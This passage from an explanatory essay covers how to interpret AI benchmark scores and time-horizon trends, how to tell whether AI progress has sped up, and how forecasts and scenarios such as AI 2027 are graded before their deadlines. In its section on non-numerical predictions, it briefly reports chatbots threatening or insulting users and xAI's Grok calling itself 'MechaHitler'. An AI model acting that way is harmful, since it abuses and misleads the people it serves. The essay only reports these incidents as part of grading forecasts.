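A benchmark score may be a poor guide to the ability named in a forecast even if the test has sound tasks, no leaks and no cheating. METR (2026) asked people who maintain software projects to review repairs by AI agents that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The study was small, with four maintainers of three projects reviewing 296 contributions, according to The Decoder. METR also warns that the agents,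 which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, but it does show that a score of 60% is no reason to expect 60% of real repairs to be ready for use.

The time horizon has a similar limit. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and allow a computer to mark the result. A task's length is the time it would take a newcomer to the project, rather than someone who has worked on it for years. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's day of work, much of which depends on earlier conversations and other people. METR also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, and almost all of its tasks are in software, machine learning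 or cybersecurity.

An average score also doesn't show how reliable a model is. A model could score 80% by always solving the same 80% of tasks, or by having an 80% chance of solving each one. Users can learn which jobs to trust the first model with, but have to check everything the second does. In practice, models fall in between. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. In a comment to the US standards agency NIST covering 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, Princeton researchers argue that evaluators should measure reliability separately from accuracy. They call their findings preliminary, but consistent with reports that AI agents perform worse in use than in tests.

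A score is therefore better evidence for a forecast that closely resembles the test. The result on T would be good evidence that a model will solve similar well-specified tasks, but weak evidence that companies will hand whole jobs over to it. Data from real work inside companies would be better evidence for the second forecast.

### When one result is enough

A single result can still settle a question. If a forecast is that a model will score at least 80% on the 50 tasks of test T under stated conditions, and one valid run produces 41 correct answers, the model has met the criterion, even if it would fall short on most other runs. The interval from 71% to 93% describes how the model would do on other tasks, which the forecast doesn't cover.

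NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Many disputes about whether a score "really" counts arise because one person is thinking of benchmark accuracy and the other of generalized accuracy. Resolution criteria usually refer to the particular test because a judge can check that, while readers tend to care about the wider ability.

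A single result can also refute a sweeping claim. If someone predicts that no AI system will score above 50% on a certain test before 2028, one valid score of 55% in 2026 proves the prediction wrong, even if the system would not repeat it.

But what the result shows depends on what "valid" means and how many runs took place. A model that solves 38 of test T's 50 tasks on average, with scores that typically vary by two tasks from run to run, would have about a 23% chance of reaching 40 in any one run, but about a 92% chance of doing so at least once in ten. If the company may choose its best run, almost any model near the threshold will eventually pass. A forecaster can prevent this by requiring the score from the first run or the average of a fixed number of runs.

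If the company changes its model before release, as OpenAI did with o3, judging the forecast about test T requires a new result from the public version.

### What to record before using a result

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance for people who run such tests. As ExecutiveGov summarises the draft, it asks them to report uncertainty, control costs, and guard against cheating, and warns that internet access can let a model look up answers. Someone who only reads the results can't control any of this, but can write down the following before deciding what a score means:

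- the exact version of the model, and whether the public can use it;
- the version of the benchmark, since even a familiar name can refer to a changed test (Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, has different limits on time and memory from its predecessor, as well as repaired tasks and fewer easy ones);
- the number of tasks, how many separate sources they come from, and whether the answers have been online;
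- the harness, with its tools, internet access, reasoning effort and spending limits;
- the number of runs, and whether the published score is the average, the best or the only one;
- the scoring rule, including what happens to cheating and unfinished attempts;
- the highest level that the test can measure reliably;
- who ran the test, who checked it, and who had access to the tasks beforehand.

On 1 December the company has given only the test's name and a score of 41 out of 50. If it adds a week later that 41 was the average of five runs in the harness its customers use, the forecaster can be fairly confident about the score, though still not about the wider ability. If 41 was instead the best of ten runs, a repeat by outsiders could easily score below 40.

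## When do results show that the pace has changed?

The score on test T came seven months before the deadline. The company may have built an unusually good model, or AI progress as a whole may have sped up. Faster progress would also bring forward rival models that could fulfil the forecast. To tell which explanation is right, a forecaster has to know how much models' scores usually differ from the trend, and then wait for more models.

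### Fitting a line to doublings

Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so on an ordinary chart they form a curve that looks flat for years and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling takes up the same height, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16, so steady doubling forms a straight line. Researchers usually fit this line by least squares, choosing the one that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is the number of doublings per month.

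Here is an invented example. Twelve models have come out two months apart, time horizons double every four months, and models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of half a doubling. For the next model, due in two months, the line gives a horizon of eight hours. The line itself is uncertain, because 12 other models would have produced a slightly different one. Its standard error at date t is

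s√(1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the scatter, n is the number of models, tᵢ are their release dates and t̄ is the average date. That comes to 0.31 doublings, so the 95% confidence interval for the line runs from 5.3 to 12.1 hours.

But the next model will also fall above or below the line. Adding 1 under the square root accounts for this and raises the standard error to 0.59 doublings. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the next model should fall, is 3.6 to 17.8 hours. With more models, the width of the confidence interval would approach zero, but the prediction interval would never get narrower than 4.1 to 15.8 hours. Anyone who checks a new model against the confidence interval will therefore conclude far too often that the pace has changed.

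### One model above the line

Suppose the next model has a horizon of 16 hours, twice what the line predicts. It looks four months early, because the line reaches 16 hours four months later. If we knew the line exactly and the errors were normally distributed, a model chosen in advance would do at least this well by chance about 2.3% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty in a line fitted to 12 models raises this to about 4%.

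People rarely choose the model in advance, though. If ten models come out and everyone discusses the best, the chance that at least one is a full doubling above the line is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%, if their errors are independent. Real models share training methods and tests, so their errors are probably correlated, which lowers the 21% somewhat. The same calculation applies when a developer runs one model on ten benchmarks and announces the best result.

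Later models can show whether the early one was lucky, whether progress made a one-time jump, or whether it is now faster. This table gives their expected distance above the old line, in doublings, if the faster trend doubles every three months:

| Explanation | Now | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-time jump | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
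| Faster trend | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |

A forecaster can rule out luck fairly quickly. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance that progress has jumped to a line one doubling higher, and a 90% chance that it is still on the old line. A model exactly one doubling above the old line is 7.4 times as likely after a jump as without one, so it should raise her 10% to 45%. A second such model should raise it to 86%, and a third to 98%. If she noticed the first model only because it was the best of ten, she should also count the other nine, and nine models on the old line would be strong evidence against a jump. Telling a jump from a faster trend takes longer, because after four months the two differ by only a third of a doubling, which is less than the usual scatter.

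In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version, but outsiders estimated that it was on trend on Epoch AI's scale. A reader commented that both claims rested on the same Anthropic data, and that converting to Epoch AI's scale simply allowed a comparison with models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had been behind on the index, so part of the apparent acceleration may have been Anthropic catching up.

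Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke and an unusually large increase in training compute, and the compute increase would be a one-time jump. The results he listed to watch for included whether Mythos would reach about six hours on METR's 80% time horizon and whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the ECI trend. In May, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to the alarm over Mythos's record on METR's 50% chart, arguing that the 80% version looked less dramatic and that Mythos was not far off the ECI trend.

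The next results were closer to the old trend, so Marcus was right to be cautious about a single record. In Epoch AI's data, the next two models to set an ECI record, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, were about six weeks and two weeks ahead of the trend line, although the line was partly fitted to them. None of the 20 or so models listed from then until mid-August beat Fable 5. Todd's October review reports that the 80% time horizon reached three hours in April and still treats six hours as a forecast for the end of the year, so Mythos apparently fell short of that.

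### Where the line starts

The pace of a trend depends heavily on which models the researcher includes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and added that growth may have accelerated in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks, with a doubling time for each of three periods:

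| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The last two columns are calculated from the doubling times. The dates are based on growth from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a month of work counted as 167 hours. Moving the start of the window by five years moves the date by 17 months. The longest window mixes today's pace with the pace in GPT-2's time, while the shortest reflects recent progress but includes few models. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024.

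The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR had also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

A later METR data file, which Dror Poleg charts on his website, includes models up to April 2026. It gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, so the choice of period still affects the estimate far more than the added models do. Newer models may not quickly settle whether the pace has changed, because METR's tests have a 16-hour limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities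 are also getting harder to measure.

### The speed-up of 2024

Someone who looks at a chart and picks a date can nearly always find a change of pace. The method in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is stricter. Epoch AI took the 17 points at which a model raised the ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend. For each date it fitted two straight lines that had to meet there, and it kept the date with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after it. (GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about 14 months earlier, scores 130.)

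A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two on AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalize each extra parameter. The bent line did better by a factor of 13.5 on AIC and 5.7 on BIC. It also did better in 90% of resampled datasets on AIC and in about 80% on BIC. This is good evidence of a speed-up, but its size and date are poorly established, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

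*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether a smooth exponential curve would fit as well as a bend, which Epoch AI had not done before. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. On the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two separate lines worked best, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study could not determine a growth rate.

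The remaining measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not particularly trained models for these conditions. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers. The speed-up may be smaller in other kinds of work.

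With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models are now improving by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. There was also a jump when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, because their trend line started 4.7 points above the older one, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old rate.

The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* questions whether reasoning models were the cause, because METR's data bend in February or March 2024, about half a year before OpenAI's o1-preview, and several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. The early date may come partly from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. These lines cannot represent a jump, so the fit moves the bend back to where they would cross. Epoch AI fitted separate lines, which cross in February 2024 when extended backwards.

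The ECI and METR's time horizon both show a speed-up, which may be real, but it seems fair to count their agreement as less than two independent confirmations. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a shared quirk of measurement could explain both results, because people design benchmarks around what current models can and can't do.

### How forecasters fared

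Around the start of 2025, when the faster trend was less than a year old, the forecasting site AI Digest asked 421 people to predict where AI would be at the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results:

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
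| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern were both lower than forecast. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of SWE-bench tasks had errors, so it doubted that faulty tasks had held down the score. OpenAI's later audit implied a limit of about 84%, which suggests that they had. On Cybench, some forecasters ignored the existing trend, and others expected companies not to disclose dangerous hacking skills. Many forecasters extrapolated revenue growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew nearly five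 times.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three levels rose. Under the squared scoring described earlier, these forecasts score 0.26 on average, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show much about the forecasters' skill.

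The panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute did worse on benchmarks. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explains, it is a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Todd joined in August 2025, and Todd's review of October 2026 compares his forecasts and the panel's with what happened:

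| Question | Typical panel forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | below 32% | 32% | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | below 23% | 23% | 53% at end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | not stated | 5.7% |
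| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | not stated | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On FrontierMath, AI Digest's forecasters expected 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, most of the panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. Part of the rise to 94% may come from Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems, but the score had passed the panel's forecasts before the correction.

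Todd counts three of his own forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. AI company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though Todd thinks they did so only slightly. The misses in the table are all in the same direction, but one unexpectedly good generation of models could have caused them all, so they are not five independent failures.

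### Expecting the old pace to return

Todd mainly explains his slow forecasts by saying that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the slower and faster trends. That was a sensible hedge for a single number, but it is an odd picture of the future, because once the trend lines are far enough apart, the result should land near one of them and probably not in the middle. An undecided forecaster should put much of the probability around each line.

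The hedge becomes a mistake when results keep matching the faster line. In the invented example, someone who still gave the old line a 50% chance after three models had scored one doubling above it would be ignoring odds of more than 40 to 1 against it. Todd says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. He had also underestimated how quickly low scores can grow. A score that doubles at a steady rate takes no longer to go from 10% to 20% than from 2% to 4%. This pattern can hold only while scores are well below 100%, since a score of 60% can't double.

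Expecting a slowdown is reasonable if there is a specific cause. Early in 2026 the post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that doubling times would go back to seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, and could not keep up that expansion once this training used a sizable share of their computing power. The post also calculated that two years of the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. So even if the old slope returned, a forecaster who went back to the old line would predict horizons that were far too short.

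The ECI had shown no such slowdown by September 2026, and the prediction runs until the end of 2027. Globaia, relaying a METR study, reports that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. The evidence from inside OpenAI is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That improvement is fast, but the 50% horizon for this work is still only a few hours, which fits Naam's argument that real work lags behind the benchmark trends.

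The latest ECI record is a single result that could be mistaken for a trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Epoch AI's September trend line gave an expected score of 167.7 for 5 November, so the model looks about five months early. The 90% prediction interval for that date ran from 164.2 to 173.7, so Fable 5.2 was just above it. The upper limit for a week later was 174.05, so the same score would then have been just inside the interval. Epoch AI has since changed the statistics behind the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so the new score and the old line may not be strictly comparable.

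The evidence will come from how long the next record takes, because its score has to be higher than 174 and so can't fall back to the September line. At 14 points a year, that line reaches 174 in about April 2027. A wait until then would suggest that Fable 5.2 was an outlier on an unchanged trend. Several higher scores before then, preferably from more than one company, would suggest a jump or a faster pace.

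## How are scenarios graded before they end?

A forecaster can compare a new ECI record with a single trend line, but AI 2027 contains dozens of predictions about test scores, money, computing power and politics. People began arguing about its accuracy within months, long before most of the predicted dates. Some calculate how fast events are progressing relative to the scenario's timeline. Others label each prediction, for example as "confirmed" or "behind".

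### The pace multiplier

In February 2026 AI Futures Project graded the numbers that AI 2027 had predicted for 2025. It gave each one a pace multiplier, which for a single measure amounts to this:

pace = time a change took in the scenario / time it took in reality

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value by October. Two to three months of the story took six to seven months of real time, so progress on this measure was 0.3 to 0.5 times the scenario's pace, depending on the exact days. The team calculated 0.44.

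If reality has not yet reached the predicted level, a grader can calculate its pace by dividing the time the scenario took to reach the current real level by the time that has actually passed. Suppose a measure doubles every three months in the scenario, going from 1 to 16 in a year, but the real measure only reaches 8 in that year. The real measure has risen by 7 of the predicted 15 units, or 47%. But the scenario reached 8 after nine months, so the pace is 9/12, or 0.75. For anything that grows by doubling, counting units makes a forecast look much further behind than counting months.

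These are the main results for 2025:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly above 1 |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon | two different trajectories | one measured trend | 1.04 or 0.66 |
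| Speed-up of AI software research from AI | higher than the team now thinks it was | an educated guess | 0.17 |

The SWE-bench figure comes directly from the scores (2.5 of the predicted 13 points), and the other figures are the team's. Computing power was mostly on pace, though the team doubted that any company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. The team combined all the measures to get its overall figure of roughly 65%.

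### Turning a pace into a date

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. That year starts 21 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months become about 32 (21/0.65) and 33 become about 51 (33/0.65), so the period would run from December 2027 to around the middle of 2029.

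In August 2026 AI Futures Project used 75%, from its revised range of 70–90%, to calculate a new date. A footnote gives the formula, in which 2025.25 stands for the start of April 2025:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1/0.75) + 2025.25 = 2027.58

That is the beginning of August 2027. The same formula turns the other published estimates into dates:

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | January 2027 becomes |
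|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest average of categories | April 2028 |
| 65% | February, headline figure | December 2027 |
| 70% | August, bottom of the range | October 2027 |
| 75% | August, figure used for the date | August 2027 |
| 84% | February, median of individual predictions | May 2027 |
| 90% | August, top of the range | March 2027 |

The formula also magnifies any uncertainty about when an event happens in the scenario. In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that AI would automate coding in late 2027 if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace. In April, it gave 2028 for the same pace. The team did not explain the difference, but it may have started from a later point in the scenario. In the timelines model behind AI 2027, the paths that match the scenario's speed reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, which becomes March 2028 at 65% of the pace.

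The calculation assumes that the pace will stay the same, but the team did not believe it would. In February it expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. After adjusting for that with its forecasting model, it moved full coding automation to mid-2028 and superintelligence to mid-2030. Kokotajlo expected the gap between them to be only about one year, not two.

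An average since April 2025 is also slow to reflect recent changes. By the end of 2025, nine months after publication, events had moved at 65% of the scenario's pace and covered 5.9 months of its timeline. By mid-August 2026, 16.5 months after publication, the average pace was 75% and events had covered 12.4 months. The latest 6.5 months of the timeline had therefore taken 7.5 months, a pace of 87%. If that pace continued, events would reach the scenario's January 2027 in June 2027 rather than August. Some of the apparent speedup may be artificial, though, because the team changed which predictions it counted.

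Kokotajlo himself gave the method little weight. In August he listed it among his sources of evidence, but it changed his forecast for automated coding by only one month.

### Earned schedule

Project managers have a similar problem with partly finished work. Their older measure of progress divides the value of the work done by the value of the work planned by that date. Near the end of a late project, this ratio stops showing the delay. If a crew takes 16 months to build a 12-kilometre road that was planned to take 12 months, its final ratio is 12/12, the same as for a crew that finished on time.

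Walt Lipke, who managed software projects for the US Air Force, proposed a solution in *Schedule Is Different* (2003). His method, called earned schedule, compares times instead of amounts:

ES = N + (EV − PV_N) / (PV_{N+1} − PV_N)

EV is the value of the work done so far, PV_N is the value of the work planned by the end of month N, and N is the last month whose target the crew has reached. The fraction adds part of a month for progress towards the next target. The pace is ES divided by the time elapsed, and the predicted total duration is the planned duration divided by the pace.

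The crew in the earlier road example had laid five kilometres after six months, so its earned schedule is five months and its pace is again 0.83. The method predicts that the road will take 12/0.83 = 14.4 months and be finished in mid-March instead of December. But a second paving machine brings the expected finish forward to early November. Earned schedule extrapolates from past progress, so it doesn't account for visible changes such as the second machine.

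Vanhoucke and Vandevoorde (2007), in *A simulation and evaluation of earned value metrics to forecast the project duration*, tested the method on thousands of simulated projects. On average it predicted the final duration better than the older methods they tested, and it worked best when most tasks had to follow one another. When many tasks run side by side, a delay in a task that no other task depends on can lower the measured pace without moving the end date. Henderson and Zwikael (2008) examined real projects in *Does Project Performance Stability Exist?* and found that such performance measures often stabilized only late in the work.

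AI 2027 predicts many developments that happen in parallel, and some delays matter more than others. Company valuations could lag for a year without delaying automated coding, while slow progress in AI's help with research would delay everything after it. Averaging all the measures treats these delays alike. There is also no agreed estimate of how much work remains, because nobody knows how much harder it is to automate the last part of AI research than the first.

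### Choices behind the 65%

AI Futures Project graded 15 predictions in February, seven of them about compute. To keep compute from making up nearly half of the average, the team averaged within each category and then across categories. This gave its scenario a grade between 58% and 66%, lower than the mean of 75% and median of 84% across the individual predictions. AI Futures Project reasonably argued that compute matters less than ability for judging the pace of AI, because the team is mostly unsure what ability a given amount of compute will produce and can track ability directly.

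The time horizon has two grades because the team had published two versions of the prediction. METR's measurements were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph the team had shared that contained an error. The graph matters for judging what the team told its readers, since many of them saw it, but the correct curve is more useful for predicting what comes next. The problem will return at the end of 2026, when one path at the scenario's speed has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks and another, from a newer model, has about a working year. The two predictions are about four doublings apart.

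The grade of 0.17 for AI's help with software research stems from a revised starting estimate. After publishing the scenario, the team learned of a METR trial in which early-2025 AI tools slowed programmers down, and concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start. As an invented example, suppose a team thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April and predicted 1.6 times a year later, but now thinks the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. Measured from the old starting point, research speed rose by 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.3, a pace of 0.17. Measured from the corrected one, it rose by 0.25, a pace of 0.83. AI Futures Project told a reader that the low grade was "arguably" too harsh. The scenario overstated how useful AI already was, which is a different mistake from overstating how fast it would improve.

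Some measures also move in jumps. A private company's official valuation, for example, changes only when it raises money. Within months of the 0.44 grade, Lifland thought valuations were about on trend because traders in private shares were valuing OpenAI and Anthropic at around $1 trillion, the scenario's figure for a leading company by April 2026. Their official valuations were still lower.

Graders even disagreed about individual scores. In October 2025 the post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) argued that the scenario was late by "weeks, not months". The scenario had predicted scores of 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on the computer-use test OSWorld for August. By the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82% and about 62%. A commenter objected that the 82% came from running many attempts in parallel and choosing the best, and that the 62% came from a revised version of OSWorld.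 Even accepting the parallel attempts, he calculated that SWE-bench scores had risen by two points a month, 33% slower than the predicted three. He concluded that the evidence pointed to "an ai-2029 or even later".

Much of this dispute was about how to express the same delay. If an event predicted for five months away happens after six, it is only one month late, but the same proportional delay over 21 months is more than four months. The post's author accepted this and calculated that a pace 25% to 33% slower would move the scenario's January 2027 events to between June and August of that year. He still considered this a small delay.

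Grades this early are also very imprecise. The post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) judged the scenario in mid-July 2025, when about 13% of the time before its most dramatic events had passed. Dating a result one month wrong changes the estimated pace by 29 percentage points after three and a half months, compared with six points after 16 and a half months.

In the August regrading, the team dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 compute, and skipped the computing power of China's leading company because data was too scarce. The team had reasons for these choices, but a reader who sees the pace rise from 65% to 75% can't tell how much of the rise came from faster progress. A grader can avoid this confusion by also applying the new rules to the old data and publishing both results.

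The team's worst prediction in August was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey chosen to measure it. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed to be a much bigger topic than a year before. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that he trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. A team member agreed that outsiders with no other evidence should also trust the survey more. He also suggested that the team should perhaps have left public attention out, because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That is right for predicting dates, but leaving it out of a grade for the whole scenario would mean removing the biggest error after seeing the result.

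### Status labels and partial credit

Many predictions are not numerical. In February, AI Futures Project judged most of these to be on pace, but such verdicts depend heavily on the grader's judgment. One prediction was that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots threatened or insulted users unprompted. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly provoked it, and the team left open whether the incident counted.

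The team also called AI's ability to help with biological weapons "on track", because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader pointed out that both companies had done so as a precaution, and that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the higher level. Another reader noticed that, on the team's graph, the story's late-2025 AI system has an 80% time horizon of a week to a month. Real models were far below that, so he asked how the predictions about that system could be mostly correct.

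The same loose label can fit quite different facts. In the scenario, China's best models are about six months behind America's. One version of the August update puts the real gap at about four months on the ECI, and another puts it at about seven. Both versions call the prediction basically right.

An independent tracker of AI 2027 uses six labels. About a year after publication, its author had sorted 53 predictions like this:

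| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The author reports that 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 that are emerging or untestable would give 27 of 31, or 87%. Counting only settled predictions would give 14 of 14, because none of the six labels means "failed". A prediction that has missed its date, such as the one about SWE-bench, gets the label "behind" at worst, as if it were still open.

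The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the next edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. Publishing both figures is good practice because readers can choose the stricter one.

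Graders are most tempted to give partial credit when a forecast joins two events. The State of AI Report had predicted that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but the court had not struck it down by the time of grading, and the report gave the prediction a partial. It also gave a partial to a forecast that opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and sway some elections in November 2026, although the effect on the elections was not yet known.

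If a two-part forecast automatically earns half credit when one part comes true, a forecaster can get that credit by attaching something almost certain to every bold prediction. For example, "The sun will rise tomorrow and AI will cure cancer by June" would earn half a point once the sun rose. It is fairer to ask for a probability for each part and score the parts separately, alongside a verdict on the whole forecast. If one part has come true and the deadline for the other is still ahead, the forecast should stay open.

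*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a long 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to keep a favourite verdict by reinterpreting new events. For test T, a grader could write on 1 December that the forecast will be off track if the company has not given a release date by the end of March.

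### Why early successes come first

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 50% chance of happening by the end of next year. If she is well calibrated, about ten will happen. If they are equally likely to happen at any time, about five will have happened halfway through the period. None of her predictions can have failed yet, because the deadline hasn't passed. She can truthfully say that all five of her settled predictions were right, but a poorly calibrated forecaster with five hits could say the same.

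A prediction that something will happen by a deadline can come true early but can fail only at the end, so early results favour people who make such predictions. This early-resolution bias works against a sceptic who predicts that 20 things will not happen by the deadline. Halfway through, any of his predictions that have been settled must be wrong, so his record might be zero out of five even if he is equally well calibrated.

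The remedy is to count all the predictions, settled or not, and compare the number of hits with the number expected by now. If 20 predictions each had a 25% chance of coming true by the halfway point, the expected number is five, give or take about two. If the forecaster had instead given each a 90% chance of coming true by the deadline, with half the hits expected by halfway, she should have had nine by then. The chance of five or fewer would be about 6%, so "five out of five" would be a sign of overconfidence. The expected number also depends on timing. If companies tend to launch products just before a deadline, fewer than half of the eventual hits should arrive in the first half.

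Epoch AI graded the 2025 survey described earlier after the deadline that all its questions shared, so it avoided the problem. AI Futures Project's February grades also covered predictions that were already due, but those predictions all came from the beginning of the story, which is the easiest part to get right. The team admitted that some of the text about how companies train their models was already true when the scenario came out.

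The early chapters may also not distinguish the scenario from rival forecasts. A sceptic who commented on *Checking in on AI-2027* said that his technical expectations did not differ much from the scenario's until the start of 2027, when its AI systems become able to do AI research almost without people.

### Scoring a forecast that is still open

A forecaster who gives a probability for every date can receive a score before the event happens. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome so far, and a score closer to zero is better. Suppose Ana gave a 40% chance that an event would happen by today, and Ben gave 10%. If it hasn't happened, Ana scores ln 0.6, or −0.51, because she gave that outcome a 60% chance. Ben gave it 90%, so he scores ln 0.9, or −0.11. Medical researchers use the same calculation for patients who are still alive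 when a study ends.

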